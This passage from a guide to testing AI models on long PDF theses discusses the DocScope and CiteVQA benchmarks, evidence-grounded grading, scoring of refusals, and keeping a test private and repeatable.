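A model can get compound 14 right by luck or from the wrong drawing, and a score based only on the final answer would count this as a success. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately grades the pages a model cites, the regions it marks on those pages, the facts it takes from them, and its final answer. The benchmark has 1,124 questions about 273 documents, which average 51 pages. A language model wrote the questions, and 13 annotators supplied the answers and marked the evidence.

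The table gives the overall accuracy of six models and how complete their evidence was when they answered correctly, all in percentages. The column for pages and facts does not depend on whether the model marked the right region.

| Model | Correct answers | Pages, regions and facts all complete | Pages and facts complete | Pages, regions and facts all incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 14.0 | 58.0 | 14.6 |
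| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0 | 17.4 | 60.5 | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 22.6 | 63.2 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 68.1 | 19.2 | 59.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 66.8 | 9.0 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7 | 29.1 | 57.5 | 19.0 |

Between 9% and 29% of the right answers came with complete evidence. GPT-5.4 had the highest share, although it answered the fewest questions correctly. In 14% to 22% of the right answers, the pages, regions and facts were all incomplete. Feng and colleagues call these answers completely unreliable, which seems too strong, because an answer that cited three of four required pages would also be in this group.

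The most common fault was giving the right pages and facts but not all the right regions. This may hardly matter for a question about a sentence, which a reader can find on the page, but it matters more for compound 14 because page 87 shows a dozen molecules.

Feng and colleagues also gave four of the models the evidence in stages. The correct pages raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 4.1 points, and adding the locations of the regions helped little. Adding the facts in words helped most and brought Sonnet to 92.0%. The locations were only coordinates in the prompt, so cropping the pages to those regions might still help. DocScope excluded low-resolution scans and chemistry papers, so it is more useful as a method than as a forecast of accuracy on a thesis.

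A stricter test gives credit only if both the answer and its evidence are right. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 1,897 questions. GPT-5.4's answers averaged 87.1 out of 100, but only 59.0% of them passed the joint test. Across the models analysed, loosely drawn boxes around the evidence caused at most 5% of the failures, while citations of the wrong page or element caused 35% to 52%.

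Coordinates are awkward to check by hand, so a library could ask the model to describe its evidence in words. For compound 14, the model would give the PDF page, the figure's label, the molecule's position in the figure and the atom labels it can see, followed by the answer. The tester would mark each part separately. This makes the answer easier to check, but it does not prove that the model used the evidence it cites.

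### Grading answers and refusals

A program should grade any question that has an exact answer. It should compare molecules by their canonical SMILES and accept a number read from a graph if it falls within a range set in advance. If a model often names the right compound but writes invalid SMILES, the tester can score the name as well.

A person or a model has to grade free-text answers. In DocScope, the grader Qwen3.6-Plus agreed with people on 97.3% of 150 answers, compared with 80.0% for the older scoring method from MMLongBench-Doc. Judging regions was harder. The best grader matched the majority of human annotators on 89.5% of 190 cases, and the annotators also agreed less with one another. Checking the location of 50 drawings by hand is probably worth the effort.

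*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends comparing automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample. In the audit of the figure-text contradiction study, for example, people confirmed only about half of the accepted diagnoses they checked. The same grader should mark every condition, preferably without being told which one an answer came from.

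Refusals need their own category. In the invented example, the model reports 34 of the 50 removed items as missing and makes up answers for the other 16. Suppose it also reports 3 present items as missing. The results should include both the 34 correct refusals and the 3 mistaken ones, because telling a model to decline when unsure usually raises both counts.

General ability is a poor guide to abstention. In DocScope, GPT-5.4 recognised 44.9% of the unanswerable questions, while the much weaker Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 73.5%.

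### Keeping the test private and repeatable

Many theses are public, so a model may have seen them during training. The library should keep the questions and the answer key off the web and check whether the provider may train on uploaded files. NIST, the US standards agency, protects its new test programme by running models on hidden data in a closed environment. A library that uses a commercial chatbot cannot do this, because the provider receives every question.

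The question-only condition detects some memorised answers, but a model may recall others only when it sees the thesis. The edited crops protect better against memorised answers because the altered drawings are new. The library should replace the crops if it repeats the test often.

For each result, testers should record the date, the exact model version, the subscription plan, the prompt, and the settings for reasoning, tools and image detail. They should also record whether they used the app or the API, and whether they attached the PDF to the chat or stored it in a project. How the PDF reaches the model can matter as much as which model is used. In *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*, the choice of text-extraction program changed accuracy on digitally produced documents by up to 15.7 points when the model received only text, but by 4.2 points when it also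 received page images.

When the provider changes the model or its handling of PDFs, the library can rerun the same 50 items and compare the results item by item. If the whole-PDF score drops but the crop score doesn't, the cause is probably the upload or the page search. The tester can start by checking whether the new version still receives the page images.
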